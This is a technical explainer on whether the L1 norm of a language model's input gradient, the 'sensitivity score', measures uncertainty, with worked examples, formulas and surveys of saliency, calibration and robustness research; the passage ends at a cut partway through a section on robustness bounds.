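# Input gradients as a measure of uncertainty in language models

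## What do sensitivity and uncertainty mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It first converts the pieces of the text into vectors (lists of numbers). For each of these numbers, we can calculate how fast the probability of the answer would change if the number changed slightly. These rates of change together form the *input gradient*, and the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) is the *sensitivity score*.

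Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, used this score to find words that a translation model had probably got wrong. They took a small value to mean that the model is robust and confident, and a large value to mean that its confidence is low. The score is attractive because it takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and no reference answers. "Uncertainty" can mean several things that often disagree, so whether the score measures it depends on which one we mean.

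### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of Australia is" into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt might become five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its *input embedding*, in a table learned in training. If each vector holds 4,096 numbers, a common size, the prompt enters the model as 20,480 numbers.

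A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Most current language models are transformers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), describes the two parts of each transformer layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to each position's vector. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "is" holds the information the model has gathered to predict the next token.

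The model multiplies that final vector by a matrix and gets one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called *softmax* turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them. The probability of "Canberra" can therefore fall because the logit of "Sydney" rose, even if the logit of "Canberra" stayed the same.

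For a longer answer the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12, even though every token was likely. The product is also the probability of one exact wording, which can be lower than the probability of the answer because different sentences can mean the same thing, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) pointed out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model gives each of these strings a probability of 0.5, each looks uncertain, although the answer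 they share has a probability of 1.

### The slope of an answer

Suppose that one of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding of "Australia" is 0.200, and that raising it to 0.201 changes the probability of "Canberra" from 0.8440 to 0.8443. The output rises by 0.0003 for an input change of 0.001, so the slope is about 0.3. The derivative is the value that this ratio approaches as the input change shrinks towards zero, and a gradient is the list of all such derivatives, here 20,480 of them. The *target* is the output quantity being differentiated. It can be a probability, its logarithm or a logit, and these give different gradients for the same prompt and answer.

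Nudging the numbers one at a time would take 20,480 extra runs of the model. *Backpropagation* computes all the slopes in a single backward pass. It starts at the output and calculates how the target depends on the numbers in the last layer. It then combines this with the slopes of the last layer to find how the target depends on the layer before, and so on down to the embeddings. This procedure applies the chain rule of calculus, computing each layer's result once and reusing it for everything below. Developers use the same algorithm to train models, but in training the target is a measure of error and the derivatives are with respect to the model's weights. The derivatives of any output quantity with respect to the weights form a *parameter gradient*. An input gradient consists of derivatives with respect to the embeddings, with the weights held fixed.

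A slope describes the model's behaviour close to one input. A large slope means that the probability would change quickly if the embedding changed, but it carries no information about the true answer. Without further argument, a large slope doesn't show that the model is unsure, let alone that its answer is wrong.

### Four things that come apart

The probability of an answer is the product above, computed for one specific string of tokens. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), it tends to show as a flatter distribution, so when the model doesn't know the answer to a hard question, the probability spreads more evenly over the candidates. *Aleatoric uncertainty* arises because several outputs are acceptable, and it can remain even when the model knows everything relevant. An answer is correct if it agrees with the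 facts, which have to be checked outside the model.

The table gives a question for each way in which these separate. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | Answer | Probability | Source of uncertainty | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." | A camel | 0.05 | Aleatoric: many answers are acceptable | Yes |
| "In which year did this village's railway station open?" | 1887 | 0.05 | Epistemic: the model is guessing | Yes, by luck |
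| "Who won the championship in 2024?" | A football club | 0.90 | Aleatoric: the question names no sport | Depends on the sport meant |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Sydney | 0.90 | None that the probability shows | No |

The desert question comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which explains why scores based on probability fail on it. If $N$ answers are equally good and the model treats them alike, each gets a probability of $1/N$. The usual uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of the probability, then rises to $\log N$ even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. The camel therefore gets the same score as the railway station, although only the station's score reflects ignorance.

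An unclear question can have the opposite effect, because a model that settles on one reading can answer with high probability, as if the question were clear. Most readers would notice what is missing from the championship example, which comes from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), but other ambiguities are harder to spot. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) discusses "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers.

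Goloburda and colleagues measured both effects. They built 539 sets of three questions on the same material: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked a key detail. They then ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method ranked good responses above bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The plain probability of the answer scored 0.58 on the single-answer questions, 0.42 on the questions with several answers, and 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and unclear questions. All 16 methods scored lower in the last two settings than in the first. The models almost never asked what the user meant when a question was unclear, and the uncertainty scores for these questions were lower than for wrong answers. The 16 methods use token probabilities, repeated samples or the model's stated confidence. None uses gradients, so these results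 don't show whether the sensitivity score has the same problem.

Goloburda and colleagues also doubt that the two classical labels fit language well. Textbooks define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but a user can remove the ambiguity in the championship question by naming the sport.

Errors like the one about Sydney are common enough to matter. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for them in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first collected factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added a harmless preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Between 10 and 40 percent of these wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The pattern held for three measures of certainty, including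 the probability of the first answer token. Even a perfect measure of certainty would therefore miss these confident errors. Many correct answers also had low certainty.

### Two ways to grade an uncertainty score

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score by whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for right answers.

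AUROC can make a score look better than it is when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 translated words are wrong, a warning that flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 correct words has an AUROC of 0.9, but only 9 of the 108 flagged words are wrong. Sible and Chiang therefore give more weight to a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged words that are wrong against the share of errors caught.

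*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident. A model can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and vice versa. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong.

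Calibration also varies between versions of the same model. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the base Mistral 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers in the school-project test had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version further trained to follow instructions, about the same share had a probability of 0.9 or more. A cut-off that suits one version would therefore fail on the other.

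The sensitivity score is not a probability, so a value such as 3.2 does not correspond to any particular share of correct answers. The raw score can have a good AUROC, but it has no calibration until someone fits a rule that converts it into a probability.

### From explanation to confidence

Input gradients were first used in machine learning to explain decisions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) differentiated a classifier's class probability with respect to its input features and treated those with large derivatives as influential. They also noted that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is flat. When the probability is near 0 or 1, this flattening is called *saturation*, and the gradient is small no matter how much the input contributes.

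Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks that classify photographs. They differentiated the logit of a class with respect to the pixels and displayed the absolute values as an image, called a *saliency map*. They reasoned that the network is roughly linear close to a given photograph, and that the size of a weight in a linear function shows how much its input counts. The network could locate objects in photographs with the help of these maps, even though its training labels had only named the objects. Its error rate was 46.4 percent in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9 percent for the winning system, which was trained on object locations.

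In text, the natural unit is the word vector. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) defined a word's saliency using the absolute derivatives of a class score with respect to the numbers in the word's embedding, though their plots differentiate the training loss instead. In "I hate the movie", "hate" stood out in all three sentiment classifiers they tried. They warned that first derivatives are only a rough guide to what a word contributes.

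A large gradient is useful for finding the word that matters to a classifier's prediction, but it is a bad sign when read as a measure of confidence. The classifier may have found the right word, or its prediction may depend too heavily on a single word, and we can't tell which from the gradient alone.

Experiments on image classifiers gave some support to the pessimistic reading. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) differentiated all the class probabilities of simple image classifiers with respect to the pixels, and took the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Across thousands of networks, those with smaller values tended to do better on new images, and the measure was also somewhat predictive for individual test images. Differentiating the logits instead worked less well. The researchers cautioned against applying the result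 to tasks where there is no reason to expect robust functions.

Other work uses parameter gradients. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) interprets their size as "re-learning-stress" and uses it to separate correct from incorrect predictions. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) builds on the intuition that a trained network should need little adjustment for inputs that resemble its training data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies a related method to question answering by language models, using the squared gradient norm to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

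Sible and Chiang returned to input gradients, differentiating the probability of a whole translation with respect to the embeddings of the source words. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from a similar intuition that a confident model's output distribution should stay stable when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. It takes gradients with respect to whichever embeddings best capture that meaning.

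The claim to test is that a small sensitivity score means the answer is robust and the model is confident, while a large score means the answer is fragile and the model is unsure. For tiny changes to the embeddings, calling the answer robust nearly restates what the score measures, but calling the model confident is a further claim that needs its own argument. Sible and Chiang treat a high score as a reason to check the word, but they do not claim that an unsure model is wrong.

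## How is the sensitivity score calculated?

We can calculate the sensitivity score for a single token or for the whole input. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, made up of the numbers $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{id}$, and let $p$ be the probability of the answer. Then

$$S(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, p \rVert_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{ik}} \right|$$

where $\nabla_{x_i}\, p$ is the part of the input gradient that belongs to token $i$. Adding up the scores of all tokens gives the score of the whole input.

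We differentiate with respect to embeddings because tokens are discrete. The numbers in the embedding of "Australia" can change by any amount, but the vocabulary has no token a thousandth of the way from "Australia" to "Austria".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, wrote down this formula for language models, adapting the saliency scores of Simonyan and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Their version has a general "model output" in place of $p$, and their example of such an output is the logit. Studies that use the formula therefore don't all differentiate the same thing. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, for instance, used the logit. (They also use the word "sensitivity" for something else, namely how much a model's answers vary when the input text changes, and call the gradient norm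 a saliency score.)

### A model small enough to do by hand

Suppose an input has two tokens, with embeddings of two numbers each: $x_1 = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $x_2 = (0.4, 0.3)$. The model multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$z = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2, \qquad w_1 = (2, -1), \quad w_2 = (0.5, 0)$$

Token 1 contributes $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ and token 2 contributes $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so $z = 1$. Suppose also that only two answers are possible. Softmax then simplifies to

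$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the answer minus the logit of its rival. For $z = 1$ this gives $p = 0.731$.

By the chain rule, the slope of $p$ with respect to an embedding is the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$, which is $p(1-p)$, times the slope of $z$ with respect to the embedding, which is just the weights. Here $p(1-p) = 0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$. The gradients and scores are

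$$\nabla_{x_1} p = 0.197 \times (2, -1) = (0.393, -0.197), \qquad S(x_1) = 0.590$$

$$\nabla_{x_2} p = 0.197 \times (0.5, 0) = (0.098, 0), \qquad S(x_2) = 0.098$$

and the total is 0.688. We can check one of the slopes directly. Raising the first number of $x_1$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises $z$ to 1.02 and $p$ from 0.7311 to 0.7350. That is a rise of 0.0039 for a step of 0.01, or a slope of 0.39.

The weights in this model are constants, so the embeddings affect the score only through $p$. In a transformer, the slopes that replace $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend on every token in the input, so changing one word can change the scores of all the others.

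### The procedure for a real model

1. *Forward pass.* Look up the embedding of each token and run the model, keeping the intermediate results. Differentiate with respect to the looked-up vectors and not the table they came from, so that a word that occurs twice gets two separate gradients.
2. *Target.* Pick the output quantity to differentiate. For the sensitivity score this is the probability of an answer token, usually the one the model ranks highest.
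3. *Backward pass.* Backpropagate from the target to the embeddings. The result has one derivative for every number in every embedding.
4. *Norm.* For each token, add up the absolute values of its derivatives.
5. *Total.* Add up the token scores, or take their mean.

Step 4 is necessary because gradient methods give one score per embedding dimension, whereas most users want one per word, as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out. Software differs in how much of this step it does. Captum, a library for explaining models built in PyTorch, returns the absolute value of each derivative by default. The user still has to add these values up, and change a setting to see the signs.

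The choice between a sum and a mean in step 5 matters when inputs differ in length. A sum tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a long prompt can get a high total even if every token has a low score. The mean removes this effect, but adding a hundred irrelevant tokens to a prompt dilutes the score of the one token that matters. In the toy model, the sum is 0.688 and the mean is 0.344. Lu and colleagues took separate means over the text that the model had to judge and the instructions around it. This is sensible because a fixed instruction adds to every total, whatever the question is.

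A word may also consist of several tokens. To get scores for the same words from models with different tokenizers, *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's score evenly among its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word.

In step 2, the target doesn't have to be a probability, and the choice of target affects how much the score merely repeats the probability. Simonyan and colleagues generated images to match a class by maximising the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall. The target can also be a measure of confidence. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the length of the model's final vector with respect to the input embeddings. A longer vector with the same direction spreads the logits further apart and makes the distribution more peaked.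 The result shows which tokens control the model's confidence, but not how confident the model is.

### Why this token and not that one?

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig found that methods such as gradient times input (explained below) usually give the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "walking".

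They therefore differentiate a difference between two outputs. With $q(y_t)$ the output for the actual token and $q(y_f)$ the output for an alternative, which they call the foil, the contrastive score is

$$S^*(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \big( q(y_t) - q(y_f) \big) \rVert_1$$

Subtracting the gradients cancels any effect that raises both outputs equally. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the logit of "barking" has gradients (3, 1) with respect to "from" and (1, −1) with respect to "dog", and that the logit of "crying" has gradients (3, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1) with respect to the same two words. Without subtraction, the scores for "barking" are 4 for "from" and 2 for "dog". After subtraction, the gradients are (0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0), so "from" scores 0.5 and "dog" scores 1.5. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". The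 toy model's logit $z$ is already contrastive because it is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.

The idea was tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one of the two is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A rule marked the word that determines which sentence is correct, here "teenagers". The input tokens were then ranked by score. The result is the average of one divided by the marked word's rank, so a method that always ranks that word first gets 1.

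| Score | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| L1 norm | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive L1 norm | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.65 | 0.71 |

(Erasure replaces a token's embedding with zeros and measures the change in the output.) The plain L1 norm did no better than random numbers on either model, and the contrast improved it only slightly. The score may still be a good measure of uncertainty, because measuring uncertainty doesn't require picking out the right word. The comparison is also an imperfect test of which words the model relied on, because the marked word is the one a grammarian would point to, and the model may have used something else.

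### Answers of more than one token

For a longer answer, append the answer to the prompt and run the model once over the whole text. This gives the probability of each answer token, given everything before it. There are then several possible targets. Sible and Chiang used the probability $P$ of the whole output. Wang and colleagues used its logarithm, the sum of the token log-probabilities, and differentiated it with respect to the embeddings of the question. These two targets are closely related:

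$$\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$$

The score based on $P$ is therefore $P$ times the score based on $\log P$. In the earlier example of a twenty-token answer with $P = 0.12$, it is about an eighth as large. For long answers, it is safer to differentiate $\log P$ and multiply by $P$ afterwards if necessary. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give $P \approx 10^{-60}$, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so a computer would round both $P$ and its gradient to zero.

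Scoring each answer token separately takes one backward pass per token, but it shows which parts of the answer are sensitive to which parts of the prompt.

We also have to decide whether the answer's own tokens count as input, since each one affects the tokens after it. Li and colleagues studied a model trained to reproduce its input sentence, and measured each word's influence by averaging the absolute derivatives over the numbers in its vector. As the output went on, the source words had less influence and the words already produced had more. A score that covers only the prompt embeddings leaves out the influence of the words already produced, so it could be small late in an answer just because the next token depends mostly on the answer's earlier tokens.

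### Time, memory and access

The backward pass for the score is faster than the one in training, which takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass because it also computes derivatives for the weights. Liu and colleagues switched off the weight derivatives and measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, on one example and one workstation graphics card. However, each backward pass handles only one target. Getting the derivatives of every number in the model's final vector would have required one backward pass per number, which means thousands for a large model.

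Wang and colleagues computed gradients for 239 models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions in 18.5 hours using eight graphics cards, or less than five minutes per model. A method that compares models by their log-probabilities, which needs no backward pass, took 6.5 hours.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A model that only generates text can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once it has computed the next layer, but backpropagation uses them again as it works back through the layers. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, storing one vector per token per layer for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 260 megabytes. Each layer produces many such vectors, so the total is several gigabytes, on top of the model itself. Storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass reduces this but takes more time.

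The backward pass also requires the model's weights. Companies that offer a model only through an online service typically return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not gradients, so only the developer can compute the score for many of the most widely used models. Wang and colleagues had to leave out closed models for this reason. Lu and colleagues included GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, in their experiments with altered texts, but computed gradients only for open models of up to 6 billion parameters.

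Someone without access to the model's weights can delete words from the prompt and measure how the probability changes, if the service reports probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 models. This method takes one extra run per word and measures the effect of a large change to the input, whereas the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes.

### Other ways to turn a gradient into a score

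Most related scores combine the same derivatives in different ways. The table lists their values for the toy model, always with the probability as the target. In the formulas, $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to token $i$, with entries $g_{ik}$.

| Variant | Formula | Token 1 | Token 2 | Keeps a sign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert g_{ik} \rvert$ | 0.590 | 0.098 | No |
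| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$ | 0.440 | 0.098 | No |
| Mean signed gradient | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{ik}$ | 0.098 | 0.049 | Yes |
| Gradient times input | $\sum_k g_{ik} x_{ik}$ | 0.157 | 0.039 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients from zero | see below | 0.185 | 0.046 | Yes |
| Erasure | $p$ minus $p$ with $x_i$ set to zero | 0.181 | 0.041 | Yes |

All six rank token 1 above token 2, but they can disagree. Suppose the gradient is (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) for token A and (1, 0, 0, 0) for token B. A ranks higher by the L1 norm (1.6 against 1), but B ranks higher by the L2 norm (1 against 0.8). The L1 norm gives more weight to a gradient that is spread over many numbers, and for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the L1 norm can be from 1 to 64 times the L2 norm. For photographs, Simonyan and colleagues used another rule, taking the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three colour channels.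 By that rule, A gets 0.4 and B gets 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm gives the largest change in the target that a step of a fixed small length can cause. The L1 norm gives the largest change when each number in the embedding can move by up to a fixed small amount. Rotating the coordinate axes of the embedding space can change the L1 norm but not the L2 norm. In the toy model, rotating the axes so that one lines up with the gradient of token 1 would lower that gradient's L1 norm from 0.590 to 0.440 without changing the model's behavior.

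Both norms discard direction. In the toy model, raising the first number of $x_1$ raises the probability and raising the second lowers it, but the score would still be 0.590 if both signs were reversed. A high score means that small changes to the token's vector can change the probability a lot, but it doesn't mean that the token supports the answer. For this reason, Yin and Neubig left the L1 norm out of a study in which ten graduate students used explanations to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. An earlier version of the paper adds that the L1 norm had done worse than the other methods on their grammar test.

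The full signed gradient keeps all of this information, but it has as many numbers as the embedding. Taking the mean of these numbers loses most of the information. For token A above, the mean is exactly zero, even though the output responds to all four numbers. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a transformer, as a text classifier and planted words for it to rely on. They found that the signed mean was much worse than either norm at locating those words.

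*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the corresponding entry of the embedding, then sums the products. The result estimates how much the output would fall if we shrank the embedding to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. For token 1, the estimated fall in probability is 0.157. Actually setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the probability by 0.181, because the curve of $p$ gets steeper as the embedding shrinks. The sign is meaningful here, since a positive score means that, to this approximation, the token's presence raises the output. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), interpretability researchers rediscovered the method and called it "attribution patching".

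A token can have a large sensitivity score even if it contributes nothing to $z$. If $x_1$ were (0.5, 1.0), its contribution would be $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1.0 = 0$, so erasure and gradient times input would both give it a score of zero. The L1 norm of its gradient would be 0.743, higher than before, because a small change in either number would still change the answer.

Rescaling also affects the two scores differently. If we doubled every embedding in the toy model and halved every weight, $z$, $p$ and gradient times input would stay the same for every input, but the total sensitivity score would fall from 0.688 to 0.344. Raw sensitivity scores from different models are therefore not comparable.

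*Integrated gradients*, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with curves that flatten out. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so every score based only on the slope at that point is zero, even though $x$ has raised the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the input doesn't help, since $0 \times 2$ is still 0. The remedy is to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

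$$\mathrm{IG}(x_i) = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, p\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral and requires $m$ forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The exact scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which provides a simple check on the approximation. In the toy model with a zero baseline, this difference is $0.731 - 0.5 = 0.231$. One point gives a total of 0.197, the same as gradient times input, and four points give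 0.224. The exact total is useless as a separate measure of uncertainty because, for a fixed baseline output, it is just the probability minus a constant.

The main weakness of integrated gradients in language models is the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero vector as missing information. The paper's own model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding can serve as its baseline. Most current language models have no mask token, and any baseline we choose for them takes the path through inputs that did not occur in training. The sensitivity score avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient at the actual input, but it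 can't detect a token's influence where the model's output is locally flat, which is the problem integrated gradients was designed to fix.

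## Why would a small gradient mean a robust and confident answer?

Treating a small gradient as a sign of robustness and confidence requires two inferences. The first is that a small gradient means a stable output, one that hardly changes when the input changes a little. We can use calculus to work out when this holds. The second is that a stable output means the model knows the answer. This doesn't always follow, because an output can be stable for reasons other than knowledge.

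### From a small gradient to a stable output

Very close to a given input, a smooth function behaves like a straight line. If we add a small amount $\delta_k$ to each number in the embeddings, the probability changes by roughly

$$p(x+\delta) - p(x) \approx \sum_k g_k\, \delta_k$$

where $g_k$ is the derivative with respect to the $k$-th number. If no number moves by more than $e$, no term in the sum can be larger than $e\,|g_k|$, so

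$$\Big| \sum_k g_k\, \delta_k \Big| \le e \sum_k |g_k| = e\, \lVert \nabla p \rVert_1$$

The largest possible change is therefore about $e$ times the total sensitivity score. The sum reaches this maximum when every number moves by the full $e$, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative. Hölder's inequality gives this limit, and also the L2 norm's limit for a step of fixed length.

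In the toy model the total score is 0.688, so the predicted change in $p$ for $e = 0.1$ is at most 0.069. Moving every number by 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers $z$ from 1 to 0.65 and $p$ from 0.731 to 0.657, a fall of 0.074. Moving every number by 0.1 in the opposite direction raises $z$ to 1.35 and $p$ to 0.794, a rise of 0.063. The prediction is close in both cases, but the fall exceeds the predicted maximum because the curve gets steeper as $z$ falls.

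Most of the evidence for this inference comes from adversarial attacks on image classifiers, which search for tiny pixel changes that make the classifier give a wrong answer. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derived the same relation for the training loss, and its experiments suggested that the straight-line term dominates in practice. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) also used the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In one ordinary network, this gradient's L1 norm averaged 3,892, and a strong attack fooled the network on every image. A version trained on attacked images averaged 37 and still classified 56 percent of the images correctly under the same attack.

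They then trained a network with a penalty to keep this L1 norm small, without showing it any attacked images. It classified 51.6 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 0 percent after ordinary training. Small gradients therefore seem to cause robustness here. The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions applied inside each layer). In a network with ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, the penalty sharply reduced accuracy on normal images and barely helped against attacks.

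### Random noise leads to a different norm

The L1 norm describes the worst case, in which all the changes work together. If we instead add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every number, each term $g_k \delta_k$ has variance $s^2 g_k^2$. Variances of independent terms add up, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(p(x+\delta)\big) \approx s^2 \sum_k g_k^2 = s^2\, \lVert \nabla p \rVert_2^2$$

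The typical change is therefore about $s$ times the L2 norm. In the toy model, the L2 norm over both tokens is 0.45, so noise with $s = 0.1$ typically changes $p$ by about 0.045.

For a real prompt, the gap between the two cases is much wider. If all 20,480 numbers in the prompt about Australia had derivatives of the same size, the L1 norm would be √20,480, or about 143, times the L2 norm. A worst-case step of 0.001 per number would then change the probability about 143 times as much as typical noise of that size, because most of the random changes in the noise cancel each other out. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the same square-root factor for classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat.

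The two norms ranked tokens A and B differently earlier because A is more sensitive to a worst-case change and B to random noise. The L2 norm is therefore the right choice for measuring robustness to noise. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses it for language models. It differentiates the probabilities of all possible next tokens with respect to a hidden state (a vector inside the model) and takes the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives.

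### Curvature, large changes and impossible directions

The straight-line approximation ignores curvature. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, supplied the missing term. They defined $\gamma$ as the largest gap between the function and its straight-line approximation for any allowed change. With $p$ as the function, their result becomes

$$|p(x+\delta) - p(x)| \le \Big| \sum_k g_k\, \delta_k \Big| + \gamma$$

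This inequality is exact. In the toy model with $e = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 0.006, which raises the limit from 0.069 to 0.075, just above the true fall of 0.074. In a real network we have to search for the worst gap, and the search may miss it. Qin and colleagues used 50 optimisation steps per search on small photographs, with the loss as the target. They found that $\gamma$ was around 10 in networks trained against weak attacks of one or two steps and around 0.1 in networks trained against attacks of four or more steps, a difference we would not see from the gradient alone.

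The changes that matter to users are also much larger than $e$, because replacing a word replaces its whole vector. In the toy model, suppose we replace token 1, whose embedding is (0.5, 0.2), with a word whose embedding is (−0.3, 0.6). The first number moves by 0.8, and $p$ falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If we instead use a word with the embedding (0.9, 1.0), the second number moves by 0.8, but $p$ doesn't change because the effects of the two numbers cancel. The original token's score is 0.59 in either case, so we can't use it to tell which replacement is harmless.

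The second replacement has no effect because of its direction, and the norm does not record direction. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only 100,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The worst-case step changes every number by exactly $e$ and will almost never land on one of those points. A large score can therefore be a false alarm if the output is steep only in directions that no change of wording produces. A small score means that the output changes little in every direction, but only for steps too small to turn one word into another.

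*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) applies the straight-line argument to prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. It uses the L2 norm of the gradient of the next token's log-probability, taken with respect to the hidden states, to limit how much that log-probability can differ between two such prompts. Liu and Chu found that language models move the hidden states of such prompts apart from one layer to the next, which makes the limit too loose to guarantee similar outputs.

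### One point does not certify its neighbourhood

For a guarantee, we need the largest gradient anywhere within reach of the input:

$$|p(x+\delta) - p(x)| \le e \cdot \max_{x'} \lVert \nabla p(x') \rVert_1$$

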